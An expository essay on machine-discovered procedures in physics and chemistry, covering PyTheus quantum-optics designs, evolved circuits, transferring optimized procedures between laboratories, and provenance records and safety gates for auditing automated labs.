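
A rule can apply more widely when it follows from theory. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes software that designs optics experiments as graphs, in which points represent paths of light and lines represent sources of photon pairs. Each line has a numerical weight, which the software adjusts until the experiment should produce the desired quantum state. One target is a NOON state, in which $N$ photons all take one of two paths and nothing in the experiment reveals which.

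Mahmoudi, Ahmadi and Nouroozi (2026), in *From Machine-Discovered Graphs to Analytic NOON State Families*, worked out why the software's NOON designs succeed. In the three-photon design, two pairs give four photons, and a detector catches one of them to signal success. If $x$ stands for a photon in one output path and $y$ for a photon in the other, the remaining three are in the combination

$$(x^2+y^2-xy)(x+y)=x^3+y^3.$$

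The mixed terms $x^2y$ and $xy^2$ cancel, so the photons never split between the paths. The algebra shows that the terms cancel only when the weight on one line is $-1$, a value that would otherwise look like an arbitrary product of the search.

Mahmoudi and colleagues extended this to any number of photons, so nobody needs a new search for each size. The rule also shows which numbers are essential. Some lines are optional, and different weights can produce the same state at different rates. The team proved that this type of experiment needs at least $N-2$ signalling photons, which their designs achieve. These mathematical results assume ideal components. With stronger light sources, one of the two proposed ways of building the designs becomes less accurate unless someone readjusts it.

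Mahmoudi and colleagues also cite recent work in which language models generated construction rules for whole families of quantum experiments, and propose automating the analysis they did by hand. Readable rules are easier to inspect than a list of weights, but a person can read a program line by line without knowing why it works. The best test is therefore whether the program's rule holds for a larger case that nobody used to find it.

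### Experiments on the proposed mechanism

Chemists faced unexplained machine discoveries more than twenty years ago, when learning algorithms began to shape laser pulses lasting less than a trillionth of a second. *Deciphering the Reaction Dynamics Underlying Optimal Control Laser Fields* (Daniel, Full and colleagues, 2003) examines a pulse that an algorithm had shaped to ionize a manganese compound without breaking it apart. The pulse consisted mainly of two subpulses. From experiments and quantum calculations, the researchers concluded that the pulse first excited the molecule and then ionized it, and that the subpulses' frequencies and the delay between them suited those two steps.

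The researchers first used simple, unshaped pulses to learn how the molecule moved after excitation. Leticia González, one of the researchers, explained in *Optimal Pulse Control Deciphered* that they could decode the optimized pulse only after understanding those general dynamics.

In *Mechanisms in Adaptive Feedback Control*, Hoki and Brumer (2005) analyzed a light-driven change of shape in a dye and found that complicated laser fields there also reached their targets in qualitatively simple ways. When they removed the laser's practical limits from the calculation, the best method was to excite the molecule with one pulse and bring it back down with another. A specialist who tries to explain every detail of a laboratory pulse may therefore be explaining features that come from the laser's limits.

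In *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge* (2024), Angello, Friday and colleagues built the search for an explanation into the optimization. They wanted light-absorbing molecules that survive long exposure to light, so their score combined how long a molecule lasted with how well it absorbed sunlight. A robot synthesized 30 of 2,200 possible molecules over five rounds, and the average score of the best five rose by more than 500%.

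After each round, the group fitted simple models to 114 calculated properties of the molecules. In these models, molecules with many triplet states (excited states in which two electrons have parallel spins) at energies around 4.0 electronvolts tended to fade faster. Chemists had mostly looked for an explanation in the lowest triplet state, which has a much lower energy.

With so many properties and so few molecules, some patterns will appear by luck. Even if none of the 114 properties mattered, about six would pass a test at the usual 5% level on average. Angello and colleagues therefore used the model to choose seven new molecules it predicted would do well and seven it predicted would do badly. The first group averaged 165 on the score and the second 97, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time if the groups were the same. One of the molecules predicted to do badly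 did surprisingly well.

That experiment confirmed that the rule had predictive value, but it did not show that high-energy triplet states cause fading. The group proposed that the solvent, chlorobenzene, absorbed energy and passed it to the molecules, because its lowest triplet state lies at 4.1 electronvolts. To test this, they changed the solvent for three of the molecules. These resisted fading 90–150% better in toluene than in chlorobenzene, and a further 10–100% better in decane.

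The gain in toluene is weak evidence for the mechanism, because toluene's triplet state has a similar energy to chlorobenzene's, and its greater chemical stability may explain the improvement. The change from toluene to decane is more informative, because decane's triplet state is too high in energy to pass on energy in this way. The gains were also larger for molecules with more states near 4.0 electronvolts, as expected if the mechanism is right.

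The group then tried a substance that removes energy from triplet states. Adding it to the solvent improved stability by 20%, but attaching it to the best molecule reduced stability by 75%. Angello and colleagues suggested that energy had passed through the attached group in two steps, and called the results fully consistent with their mechanism. Their explanation may be right, but it needs its own test because they added it after an unexpected result.

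The strongest example of a built experiment comes from quantum optics, where photons were entangled without the usual steps. Two photons are entangled when their shared quantum state cannot be split into a separate state for each. In standard entanglement swapping, researchers start with two entangled pairs and jointly measure one photon from each. This entangles the other two photons, even though they have never interacted.

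When Krenn's group asked PyTheus for a way to do this, its design used neither entangled pairs at the start nor a joint measurement. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. A mathematical analysis showed that the design should work. The software had applied an effect from multiphoton interference, another area of quantum optics, to the task.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, built it at Nanjing University, with Krenn as a coauthor. Four sources can each emit a pair of photons, and the experimenters keep only events in which each of four paths contains one photon. This can happen if sources 1 and 2 fire, or if sources 3 and 4 fire. In one case, the photons in the outer paths are both vertically polarized (V), and in the other they are both horizontally polarized (H). Because nothing reveals which sources fired,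 the outer photons end up in the state

$$\frac{|HH\rangle+|VV\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which is entangled.

The group measured the polarization of the outer photons at two angles each and combined the four correlations into a number $S$. If each photon's results are fixed from the start and the choice of angle for one cannot affect the other, $S$ cannot exceed 2. The group found 2.27 ± 0.08. A fuller measurement of the state gave a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 means a perfect match with the intended state.

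The explanation also led to a new prediction that one of the inner photons need not be detected if sources 2 and 3 are weak enough, because the unwanted events then become rare. Wang and colleagues turned those sources down and still found entanglement, with a fidelity of 0.614 (any value above 0.5 is sufficient evidence of entanglement). Standard entanglement swapping requires detecting both inner photons, so this result is good evidence for the proposed mechanism as well as for the original design.

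### When a plausible explanation is false

An effect can be real even if its explanation is wrong. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (2025) reported that interference among four photons violated a Bell inequality by more than four standard deviations. The experimenters attributed the violation to the impossibility of telling where the photons came from, not to entanglement.

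Two replies disputed that explanation. *Simple explanation of apparent Bell nonlocality of unentangled photons* (2025) accepts that the experiment showed an interference effect, but attributes the apparent violation to how events were selected and normalized. The experimenters kept only events with one photon in each detector, and their settings changed how often such events occurred. According to this reply, the settings controlled the strength of the source rather than what each detector measured. *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?* (2025) also attributes the violation to the selection, and notes that classical toy models can produce violations in the same way.

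Suppose two people each choose one of two settings and toss a coin. A referee looks at the settings and results, then keeps only matching tosses for three of the four combinations of settings and only mismatches for the fourth. The remaining tosses give $S=4$, far above the limit of 2, even though the coins are independent. The criticism is convincing about how to interpret the test. Other laboratories should check whether the settings affect which runs they discard. Otherwise, they may propose an elegant mechanism for a pattern that the discarding created.

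To test an explanation, its supporters should write down a prediction that a rival explanation contradicts, and then run the experiment. They can block the proposed mechanism while changing as little else as possible, then restore it to see whether the advantage returns. In Oxford, for example, tilting the realigned trap again should bring back the benefit of the elliptical field. Predicting the size of the change makes the test harder to pass by luck.

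A laboratory can also test whether people understand an explanation. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) adopts a criterion from the philosophy of science that links understanding with the skill to use a concept without exact calculation. A laboratory could give a specialist ten pairs of equally jagged ramps, where one ramp in each pair scored well and the other badly, and ask which should be better according to the explanation. Someone guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. A specialist who can explain the bad ramps as fluently as the good ones has not found the reason for the difference.

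### Whether reliance needs an explanation

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that much of the worry about unexplained AI in science ignores how scientists use it. He separates how someone arrives at an idea from the evidence for it. If an opaque model only suggests the idea and scientists then establish it by other means, the opacity does not weaken the result. Opacity matters much more when the model's output is itself the evidence. In the entanglement experiment, for example, nobody needs to know how PyTheus arrived at the design, because a calculation and a measurement support it independently.

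A further problem is that people may still not understand why a discovered procedure works after the search is over. Measurements justify the claim that the jagged rubidium ramps beat the smooth ones on that apparatus, but not the claim that the same ramps would work in a trap twice as large. Duede's distinction is still useful here because it leads people to ask which claim they need to justify.

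In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation added to a model afterwards cannot match it in every case, because it would then be the same model. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which those are. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand from the start, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the data have meaningful features.

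Her argument concerns models that make predictions, but a laboratory can apply it by restricting the search to procedures with a few meaningful parameters. It can then measure how much performance the restriction loses. At Sandia, two meaningful parameters seem to achieve most of what the four obscure ones did. In the rubidium trap, the smooth ramps reached only 55% of the optical depth of the jagged ones, so insisting on simple shapes would have greatly reduced performance.

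Others reply that reliability can be enough. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque computer process if it reliably gives correct results, and that testing, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures can establish that reliability. Alex John London makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects.

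The reliability argument is the most convincing of these for routine use. If a procedure has passed its tests, runs under the same conditions and can do little harm, demanding an explanation would only delay it. The argument is much weaker when a laboratory wants to change the scale or the material, or when the feared failure is too rare to appear in any practical number of runs. At T2, knowing about the second reaction would have been more useful than another hundred successful batches. In such cases, the laboratory needs a mechanism that has survived an attempt to disprove it. A mechanism that only sounds right should not be used to extend the procedure's permitted use beyond what its test results support.

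## Repeating the procedure on another day or in another laboratory

A discovered procedure is tuned to the apparatus on which the search ran. The optimizer kept whatever raised the score there, including settings that only compensate for a crooked coil or a heater that runs cold. People who design procedures also work around such faults, but they usually know they are doing it. When the mechanism is unknown, nobody can list the properties the apparatus must have for the procedure to work, so the first sign that one is missing may be a failed run on another day or in another building.

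### Commanded, realized and observed conditions

Xu and colleagues distinguish three descriptions of the same experiment. The commanded condition is the setting the software sent, the realized condition is what the apparatus did to the sample, and the observed condition is what the sensors recorded.

Suppose an optimizer finds that a reaction gives the best yield with the heater set to 80 °C. The sample reaches only 74 °C, but the sensor reads 79 °C because it touches the heating block instead of the sample. The laboratory would probably report that the reaction works best at 80 °C, or perhaps 79 °C, when the best temperature is 74 °C.

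The mistake does no harm on the first apparatus, where a setting of 80 °C keeps bringing the sample to 74 °C. In a second laboratory with a better heater, the same setting might bring the sample to 79.5 °C. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, the reaction then runs $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, times as fast. Matching the original sensor reading of 79 °C hardly helps, because the sample will be at 79 °C if the second laboratory's sensor is accurate and sits in the liquid. The second laboratory can match the original conditions only if somebody measured the sample's temperature of 74 °C on the first apparatus.

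In general, let $u$ be the command and $x=h(u)$ the realized condition, where $h$ describes the apparatus. The search ends at a command $u^*$ that produces the best realized condition, $x^*=h(u^*)$. A second apparatus has a different function $h_2$, so it needs the command that solves

$$h_2(u)=x^*.$$

This works only if $x$ includes everything that affects the result. The yield might also depend on how quickly the sample warms, or on traces of metal from the stirrer. Two laboratories could then get different yields even if both held their samples at 74 °C.

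Fast sequences have the same problem with timing. Suppose the settings of an atom trap change every millisecond, but its magnetic field approaches each new value with a time constant of two milliseconds. The field completes only $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, of each jump before the next change. A field that responds four times as fast completes 86%, so the same list of jagged settings would expose the atoms in that trap to much larger swings in the field.

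It is therefore worth measuring the actual conditions directly, for example with a second thermometer in the sample during a few test runs. The measurement has to capture the right quantity. Xu and colleagues point out that a balance measures how much material a robot delivered, but a camera image of the robot near the vessel may not show that amount.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

An electronics experiment shows how strange this dependence on the apparatus can be. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary search for a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. Thompson used 1,800 bits to configure a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's logic cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles per second) from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at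 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer. A clock or a capacitor to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither.

Each candidate received ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone $t$ to give a reading $i_t$, and the score was

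$$F\propto\left|\,k_1\sum_{1\,\text{kHz}}i_t-k_2\sum_{10\,\text{kHz}}i_t\,\right|.$$

Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit passing its input straight to its output scored zero. With equal constants, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search could not progress beyond them.

The search bred 50 circuits at a time for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. Its ancestors' output had often wandered between the two voltages in shapes that would look absurd to a digital designer. The chip's gates are small groups of transistors, and evolution had used their full physical behavior instead of only their on and off states.

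To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold randomly chosen cells at constant values and keep each change that did not lower the score. Some losses were too small for the program to detect but added up, so he also watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, although its output was not connected to anything.

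Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis linked them to sensitive delays in nearby signals but did not fully explain how the circuit measured time. Anyone who had simplified the circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed cells it needed.

Thompson loaded the final population of 50 circuits into a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours at five seconds per test, the population again included a perfect circuit. When Thompson moved the new population back, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly. A laboratory that keeps several good solutions therefore has a better chance of moving one successfully than a laboratory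 that keeps only the best one.

During the search, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone started dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on the electrical properties of its parts, which change with temperature.

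The circuit tolerated a range of 10 °C and got worse gradually outside it, though retellings sometimes exaggerate its sensitivity. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for example, describes it as working only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. Its tolerance matched the temperatures it had been exposed to during the search, which suggests that searching under more varied conditions could make such procedures more robust. Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A laboratory with several similar machines could do the same, and one with a single machine could deliberately vary that machine's conditions during the search.

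Moving an evolved circuit to another chip can be much harder than moving it within one. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. A simple oscillator the group designed by hand ran on all four chips it was tried on, at frequencies within 6% of one another. The evolved circuit was not very stable even on its original chip, where its frequency varied by up to 100 cycles per second, so it may transfer unusually badly.

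Thompson's explanation for the difference is that engineers restrict how the parts of a circuit can affect one another, because otherwise they could not predict what it would do. These restrictions leave some of the hardware's capabilities unused, but they make the design more tolerant of small differences between chips. An optimizer that tests candidates on a single apparatus does not select for this tolerance.

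### What working laboratories have shown

The main published claim of stability for cold atoms comes from Tranter and colleagues, who reported that the ranking of their rubidium-trap solutions stayed steady. The ranking is useful for choosing among the solutions, but it would stay the same if they all lost a fifth of their optical depth. The claim also covers only one trap. The regular re-optimization at Argonne suggests that drift is large enough to be worth correcting.

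Chemists have tried to make procedures portable by writing them as programs. The Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot from the University of Glasgow, made three pharmaceuticals automatically in *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019). Its early programs consisted of low-level instructions for that particular machine. Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020), in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis*, literature, introduced the Chemical Description Language, or XDL, which describes the chemistry separately from the hardware. It works as follows:

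1. A chemist writes the procedure in steps such as "add", "separate" and "evaporate", or software extracts them from a published text for the chemist to correct.
2. A map of the robot lists its modules and how they connect.
3. A compiler matches the steps to the modules and reports any that are missing or unsuitable.
4. It breaks each step into smaller ones until only basic hardware operations remain. Recrystallizing, for example, becomes heating, stirring and cooling.
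5. It adds steps that the particular machine needs, such as rinsing shared tubing.

The group used the system to make 12 compounds on the Chemputer, including the anesthetic lidocaine in 53% yield. They also ran a published synthesis of a metal-oxide cluster on a second robot with a completely different set of instructions. That robot could not heat or filter, so it could run only some of the Chemputer's procedures. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) likewise calls XDL independent of hardware, but only for platforms with the necessary modules.

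A program of this kind consists mainly of commands. If a step heats a reactor to 87 °C, the compiler can check that the heater's range includes 87 °C. That check does not show whether the liquid in two different reactors warms at the same rate or reaches the same temperature.

Direct tests across laboratories support this distinction. The Cronin Group, which developed XDL, reports that its researchers completed three synthesis projects by sharing programs between robots, laboratories and countries. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review that covers this work, reports four hardware configurations in two laboratories. It also reports that people did some of the steps by hand, and that differences in materials, drying and crystallization still needed investigation. Drying and crystallization depend heavily on details such as airflow, cooling rate and vessel surface, which a written step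 can easily leave out. In November 2026, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* still described practical deployment as specific to each kind of chemistry and requiring a lot of repeated engineering.

In *Cross-laboratory validation of machine learning models for copper nanocluster synthesis*, Montoya-Gonzalez, González-Huerta and colleagues (2025) remotely programmed experiments at two automated facilities, one in Texas and one in Pennsylvania. They trained a model on 40 samples to predict whether a set of conditions will produce copper nanoclusters, which are tiny groups of copper atoms. They present the work as demonstrating reproducibility across instruments. However, the abstract doesn't report how often the two sites' results agreed, and a model's accuracy on results from both sites would not measure this.

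Studies that run one automated procedure at several sites and publish an agreement rate seem to be rare. None of the work above gives a figure that a laboratory could use to estimate its own chance of success. Agreement between sites is also useful only if the measurement is sound. Two sites that use the same faulty analysis software could misidentify a powder in the same way, and critics alleged this kind of misidentification at the A-Lab.

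### Recalibrate, optimize again or react

When a procedure's score drops on the original apparatus, the laboratory can restore the old conditions, search for new settings, or use a reactive policy that changes the settings during each run.

**Recalibrating** keeps the procedure and corrects the apparatus. If a setting of 80 °C now brings the sample to only 71 °C because the heater is worn, the operator can detect this with a thermometer in the sample, and raising the setting to about 83 °C may restore 74 °C. The earlier tests still cover the procedure as long as the sample is under the same conditions as before, which a few runs against the baseline can confirm. But the heating block is now hotter than it was in those tests, so the operator should check that nothing touching it could decompose.

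Recalibration fails if the important change is in something nobody measures. It can also make results worse if the procedure had been compensating for the repaired fault, as with the crooked coil at Oxford.

Optimizing again can correct for changes that nobody has identified, but it creates a new procedure. If the apparatus and the goal are unchanged, the earlier work on the score, the held-back measurement and the hard limits still applies, but the reruns, disturbance tests and failure counts do not automatically carry over to the new settings. A laboratory that searches every week and needs 300 clean runs after each search may spend most of its time testing. Frequent searches therefore make the most sense where a failure does little harm, as in a cold-atom trap.

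Elsewhere, the laboratory can restrict the new search to the region that its disturbance tests already covered. This region should stay centered on the procedure that passed the full tests. If it is recentered each week on the best-scoring procedure, weekly steps of 1% of a setting's range could move that setting across half its range in a year. Someone should also plot the settings over time, because a steady change in one of them may be the only sign of a failing part while the score still looks good.

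*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling* (Peters, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reactive policy cooled a single cesium atom at MIT. A focused laser beam trapped the atom between the mirrors of an optical cavity. The atom's motion changed how much light passed through the cavity. The policy, a neural network, used recent readings of this light to repeatedly adjust the trap's strength and slow the atom down.

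Each experimental run took at least a second, so the group trained the network first in a simulation and then on the apparatus. The resulting policy reduced the atom's energy along the measured direction with a time constant of 388 microseconds, or about two oscillations of the atom. The corresponding temperature fell from 429 to 45 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. With the same light but no feedback, the atom cooled much more slowly. The cooling curve includes only atoms that were still in the trap at the end. Hotter atoms are probably more likely to escape, so this might make the cooling look somewhat better than it was.

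The group also tested the policy on the apparatus with laser frequencies and light levels different from those used in training, and measured how often the atom stayed trapped. The simulation predicted the trends well on one side of the atom's resonance but not on the other, where energy levels missing from the model became important. The broader comparison with a conventional controller was done entirely in simulation. A policy trained only in simulation applied about twice the conventional controller's peak damping force and cooled atoms faster, while losing a similar number of them. This comparison can't show whether the extra training on the apparatus made the policy more robust, because the simulation leaves out some of the effects that training exposed it to.

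A reactive policy can correct for changes that appear in its measurements, but it also depends on the sensor. If a thermometer drifts until it reads 5 °C low, a policy that holds the reading steady overheats the sample by 5 °C, whereas a fixed sequence of heater powers would be unaffected. A reactive policy also cannot respond to changes the sensor doesn't detect. Peters and colleagues' light signal mainly showed motion in one direction, and they recognized that the policy might heat the atom in the others. They therefore used survival as their main experimental measure, since an atom heated in any direction is more likely to escape.

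Earlier tests of a fixed policy still count on a new day if the conditions and sensor errors stay within the range tested. Tests of a fixed sequence don't carry over to a reactive policy, because the policy can produce sequences that nobody has run. A reactive policy needs tests from many starting conditions, including some with false, frozen and delayed readings. If the network keeps learning during normal use, each updated version needs the same treatment as a newly discovered procedure. The driver limits and interlocks remain necessary in every case.

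### A transfer test

A test in a second laboratory should show how much of the procedure depends on the first apparatus rather than on the underlying physics or chemistry. Before that test, the first laboratory can change one thing at a time, such as the operator, the batch of material or the heater, because a failure is much easier to trace when only one thing has changed.

The first laboratory should send the commands and measurements of the conditions they actually produced, including how those conditions changed over time. It should also send the baseline procedure, several near-equal solutions and the results of the disturbance tests. It should include settings that failed, so that the second laboratory knows where to be careful. If the product is stable, it should send a sample too.

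Xu and colleagues argue that a result transfers only if four things stay the same: the scientific endpoint, the variables that describe the sample, the effect of each action, and the relation between the measurement and the sample. Stirring at 300 revolutions per minute, for example, may mix a wide vessel well but a tall one badly. Both laboratories should therefore agree in advance on the goal, the materials, the analysis, and the rule for excluding runs. The second laboratory has to base its safety limits on its own equipment.

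**What to retune.** The second laboratory can then go through these stages, comparing each result with its own well-tuned baseline in alternating, blinded runs:

1. Run the commands exactly as sent. If different realized conditions could be dangerous, skip this stage.
2. Adjust the commands until the realized conditions match those from the first laboratory.
3. Let the optimizer make a fixed number of trials close to those settings.
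4. Give the same optimizer the same number of trials starting from the baseline, without any information from the discovered procedure.

If the procedure succeeds at the first stage, it tolerates the differences between the two machines. If it succeeds only at the second, the differences that mattered were in conditions the laboratories measured. Success only at the third suggests that something unmeasured also matters, or that the matching was too rough. If the fourth stage does just as well as the third, the search method has transferred, but the procedure has added little.

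The laboratories should choose a threshold for success before the first run and express it relative to the local baseline. Optical depth, for instance, depends strongly on the shape of the trap, so another rubidium trap need not match the original figure. If the laboratories require half of the original 81% advantage and the second trap's baseline optical depth is 300, the transferred ramps have to reach about 420.

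If the product can be shipped, each laboratory should make a sample and measure both samples. Suppose the first laboratory measures its own sample at 90% pure and the second laboratory's at 80%, while the second laboratory measures the same two samples at 80% and 70%. The laboratories' results for their own samples differ by 20 points, 90% against 70%. Ten of those points come from making the product, since both laboratories find the first sample 10 points purer. The other ten come from measuring it, since the first laboratory's readings are 10 points higher for both samples.

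One successful transfer to a second laboratory is still weak evidence that the procedure will work in a third. If each laboratory counts as an independent trial, the formula used earlier for clean runs gives an upper bound on the share of laboratories where the procedure would fail. That bound is 95% after one success, 78% after two and 26% after ten. Hundreds of extra runs in the second laboratory do not lower it, because they all use the same apparatus.

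## Keeping records that an auditor can check

A laboratory that receives a machine-discovered procedure can test it, but it cannot watch the search that produced it and has to judge that search from records. Safety inspectors, journal reviewers and later managers have to do the same. Theory gives them little to compare an unexplained procedure with, so they need a provenance record, a time-stamped account that links each result to the commands, devices, materials, software versions and people that produced it.

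### What an outsider needs

The record should include every trial, including those that failed, stopped early or gave an unclear reading. Suppose a laboratory reports 300 clean runs, which puts the failure rate below about 1%. If it left out three failed runs because it blamed the equipment for them, the full record is three failures in 303 runs, and the upper bound rises to about 2.5%. An auditor can spot the omission if the software gives each run a consecutive number before it starts, because a deleted run leaves a gap.

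Every change to the cost function needs a version number and a dated reason. In the MIT condensate search, for example, scores computed with different exponents were not directly comparable. An auditor should also check whether the people who made a change had already seen the results it affected.

The record should contain the limits in force during each trial, every command that a limit blocked or altered, and every override, with the name of the person who allowed it. Auditors need the overrides because a month in which a cutout never tripped is not evidence of safe operation if someone had bypassed it.

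Software versions and calibration records show which trials are comparable. Xu and colleagues recommend measuring reference materials and blanks throughout a campaign. If one of these checks fails, the laboratory should pause the search, set aside all results since the last good check, and recalibrate. The checks must be dated so that the laboratory can tell how far back the problem might go. With a check every 50 trials, a failure puts at most 50 results in doubt.

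Keeping the raw data lets someone else repeat the analysis. The A-Lab's critics lacked the original files, which weakened both their critique and the laboratory's defense. Some instruments now produce data so quickly that software filters the signal before storing it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends recording what the software removed and why, since nobody can examine the discarded data later.

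Each sample needs an identifier that links it to the batch it came from. Otherwise, five readings of one batch can look like five independent preparations.

Xu and colleagues would have the laboratory write down its question, its criterion for success, the permitted operations and the available resources before the first trial. For each final claim, they also want a list of the candidates considered and the rule for confirming them. An auditor can use that list to tell whether the laboratory confirmed its only candidate or one picked from 40, which may have looked best by chance.

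### A sample record for one trial

The following record is from an invented trial that uses the misleading heater from the previous section. The yield comes from a chromatogram, a trace from an instrument that separates the products. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Part of the record | Entry for trial 214 | Question it helps an auditor answer |
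|---|---|---|
| Sample | Vial B7-03, taken from batch B7 | Was this a new preparation or another portion of one already tested? |
| Proposal | 84 °C for 30 minutes; optimizer version 1.8, using trials 1–213 | What did the optimizer request, and from which data? |
| Limit | Reduced to 80 °C under limit file 5; no override | Which setting produced the score? |
| Execution | Accepted 02:14:07, completed 02:44:10; heater clock 2 seconds fast | Did the device finish, and in what order did events happen? |
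| Conditions | Block sensor 79 °C, sample thermometer 74 °C; last calibration November 3 | What temperature did the sample reach? |
| Raw data | Chromatogram file and its hash | Can someone recalculate the yield from the original file? |
| Score | Yield 71%, cost 0.29; analysis version 2.4, cost function version 3 | Which other trials have comparable scores? |
| Human action | 02:31, operator 12 straightened a tilted vial by remote control; 4 minutes | Did the trial need a person to finish? |
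| Outcome | Completed and kept under exclusion rule 2 | Did the laboratory apply its exclusion rule? |

One record can reveal a simple mistake. For example, it might show that the surrogate model learned from the 71% yield paired with 84 °C, a setting the heater never used.

Comparing many records can reveal a bias. Suppose operators repaired 80 trials during a campaign. If the laboratory kept 38 of the 40 with good scores but only 10 of the 40 with bad ones, its exclusions made the procedure look more reliable than it was. Each exclusion might have had a sensible reason, so an auditor reading them one at a time might not notice the bias.

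Even a complete record cannot show that operator 12 described the repair honestly or that the sample thermometer was in the liquid. An auditor should also visit the apparatus and have the laboratory repeat a few recorded trials.

### Linking every action to its cause

Most laboratories already have logs, but usually a separate one for each device. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a shared format that connects these logs. The design would let an AI model control a robot arm and the instruments around it, and record how each action came about.

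The model would control a device such as a heater through typed calls. Each call would contain a role ("heater"), an operation ("Set"), and parameters with units, such as a temperature in degrees Celsius and a time in seconds. Software would check the call against the role's permitted range, 4 to 150 °C in one example, and translate it into the low-level codes that the device's manufacturer uses. Each call would also specify how long to wait and what counts as finished. A unique key would prevent the system from carrying out a call twice if the network resends it, which is important for a command such as "add 5 milliliters".

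The system would record proposals, gate decisions, dispatches, acknowledgments, completions and compensations (attempts to correct a failed step). Each event would list the earlier events that caused it. An auditor could trace these links back from a bad result to see whether the model proposed the wrong action, the safety gate stopped a correct one, or the device failed. In an ordinary log, all three might appear only as a missing measurement.

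**Clock offsets.** Device clocks rarely match exactly. Suppose a cutout opens at 02:20:04 by its own clock and an operator sends a stop command at 02:20:03 by the server's clock. The operator seems to have acted first. But if the cutout's clock is two seconds ahead of the server's, the cutout actually opened at 02:20:02, before the command. Zhang and colleagues would therefore store the device's time, the control system's time and the measured offset between them. The order in which messages arrive does not reliably show which event happened first, because one message may take longer to travel than another.

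**Gate decisions.** Before dispatching an action, a safety gate would check the format, the availability of devices and the margin to each physical limit. The gate has the same name as the Safe-SDL framework, but its mathematics is different. It combines the margins for temperature $T$, contact force $F$ and the distance $d$ between the robot and protected glassware:

$$m=\min\left\{\frac{T_{\text{crit}}-T}{s_T},\ \frac{F_{\max}-F}{s_F},\ \frac{d-d_{\text{safe}}}{s_d}\right\}.$$

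Dividing by the scales $s$ makes temperature, force and distance comparable. Suppose that a vessel is 12 °C below its limit with a scale of 20 °C, the force is 8 newtons below its limit with a scale of 10 newtons, and the arm has 2 millimeters to spare with a scale of 10 millimeters. The margins are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, so the smallest margin, $m$, is 0.2. A gate that requires 0.3 blocks the action. If somebody changes the distance scale to 5 millimeters, $m$ becomes 0.4 and the gate allows the same movement. The record therefore has to include the version of the formula as well as the decision. In this design, the system cannot dispatch an action until it has stored the proposal and the gate's decision.

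An auditor could replay a recorded run in three ways. A dry run repeats only the format and safety checks. A simulated replay sends the actions to a software model of the laboratory. A hardware replay uses the real devices, but only for operations on an approved list and with a person's consent. The software then compares the events and measurements from the replay with those from the original run. For an unexplained procedure, only the hardware replay can test the result, because the simulation may lack the effect that makes the procedure work.

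### What Zhang and colleagues have built

Much of this design is still a specification.

| Part | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control engine, device adapters and connections | Built |
| Database of commands, device events and messages to and from devices | Built |
| Common roles for interchangeable devices | Specified; full compatibility tests pending |
| Linked events with clock offsets | Specified; the database stores the time at which it received each message |
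| Safety gate | Specified; safety tests on hardware pending |
| Replay | Specified; end-to-end validation pending |
| AI model that chooses the actions | Specified; training pending |

The existing database is useful because it keeps the original messages between computer and device, which many laboratories don't. But it cannot yet connect a measurement to the proposal and gate decision behind it. Nobody has shown that an auditor using the full system would find more errors, or find them faster, than one using ordinary logs.

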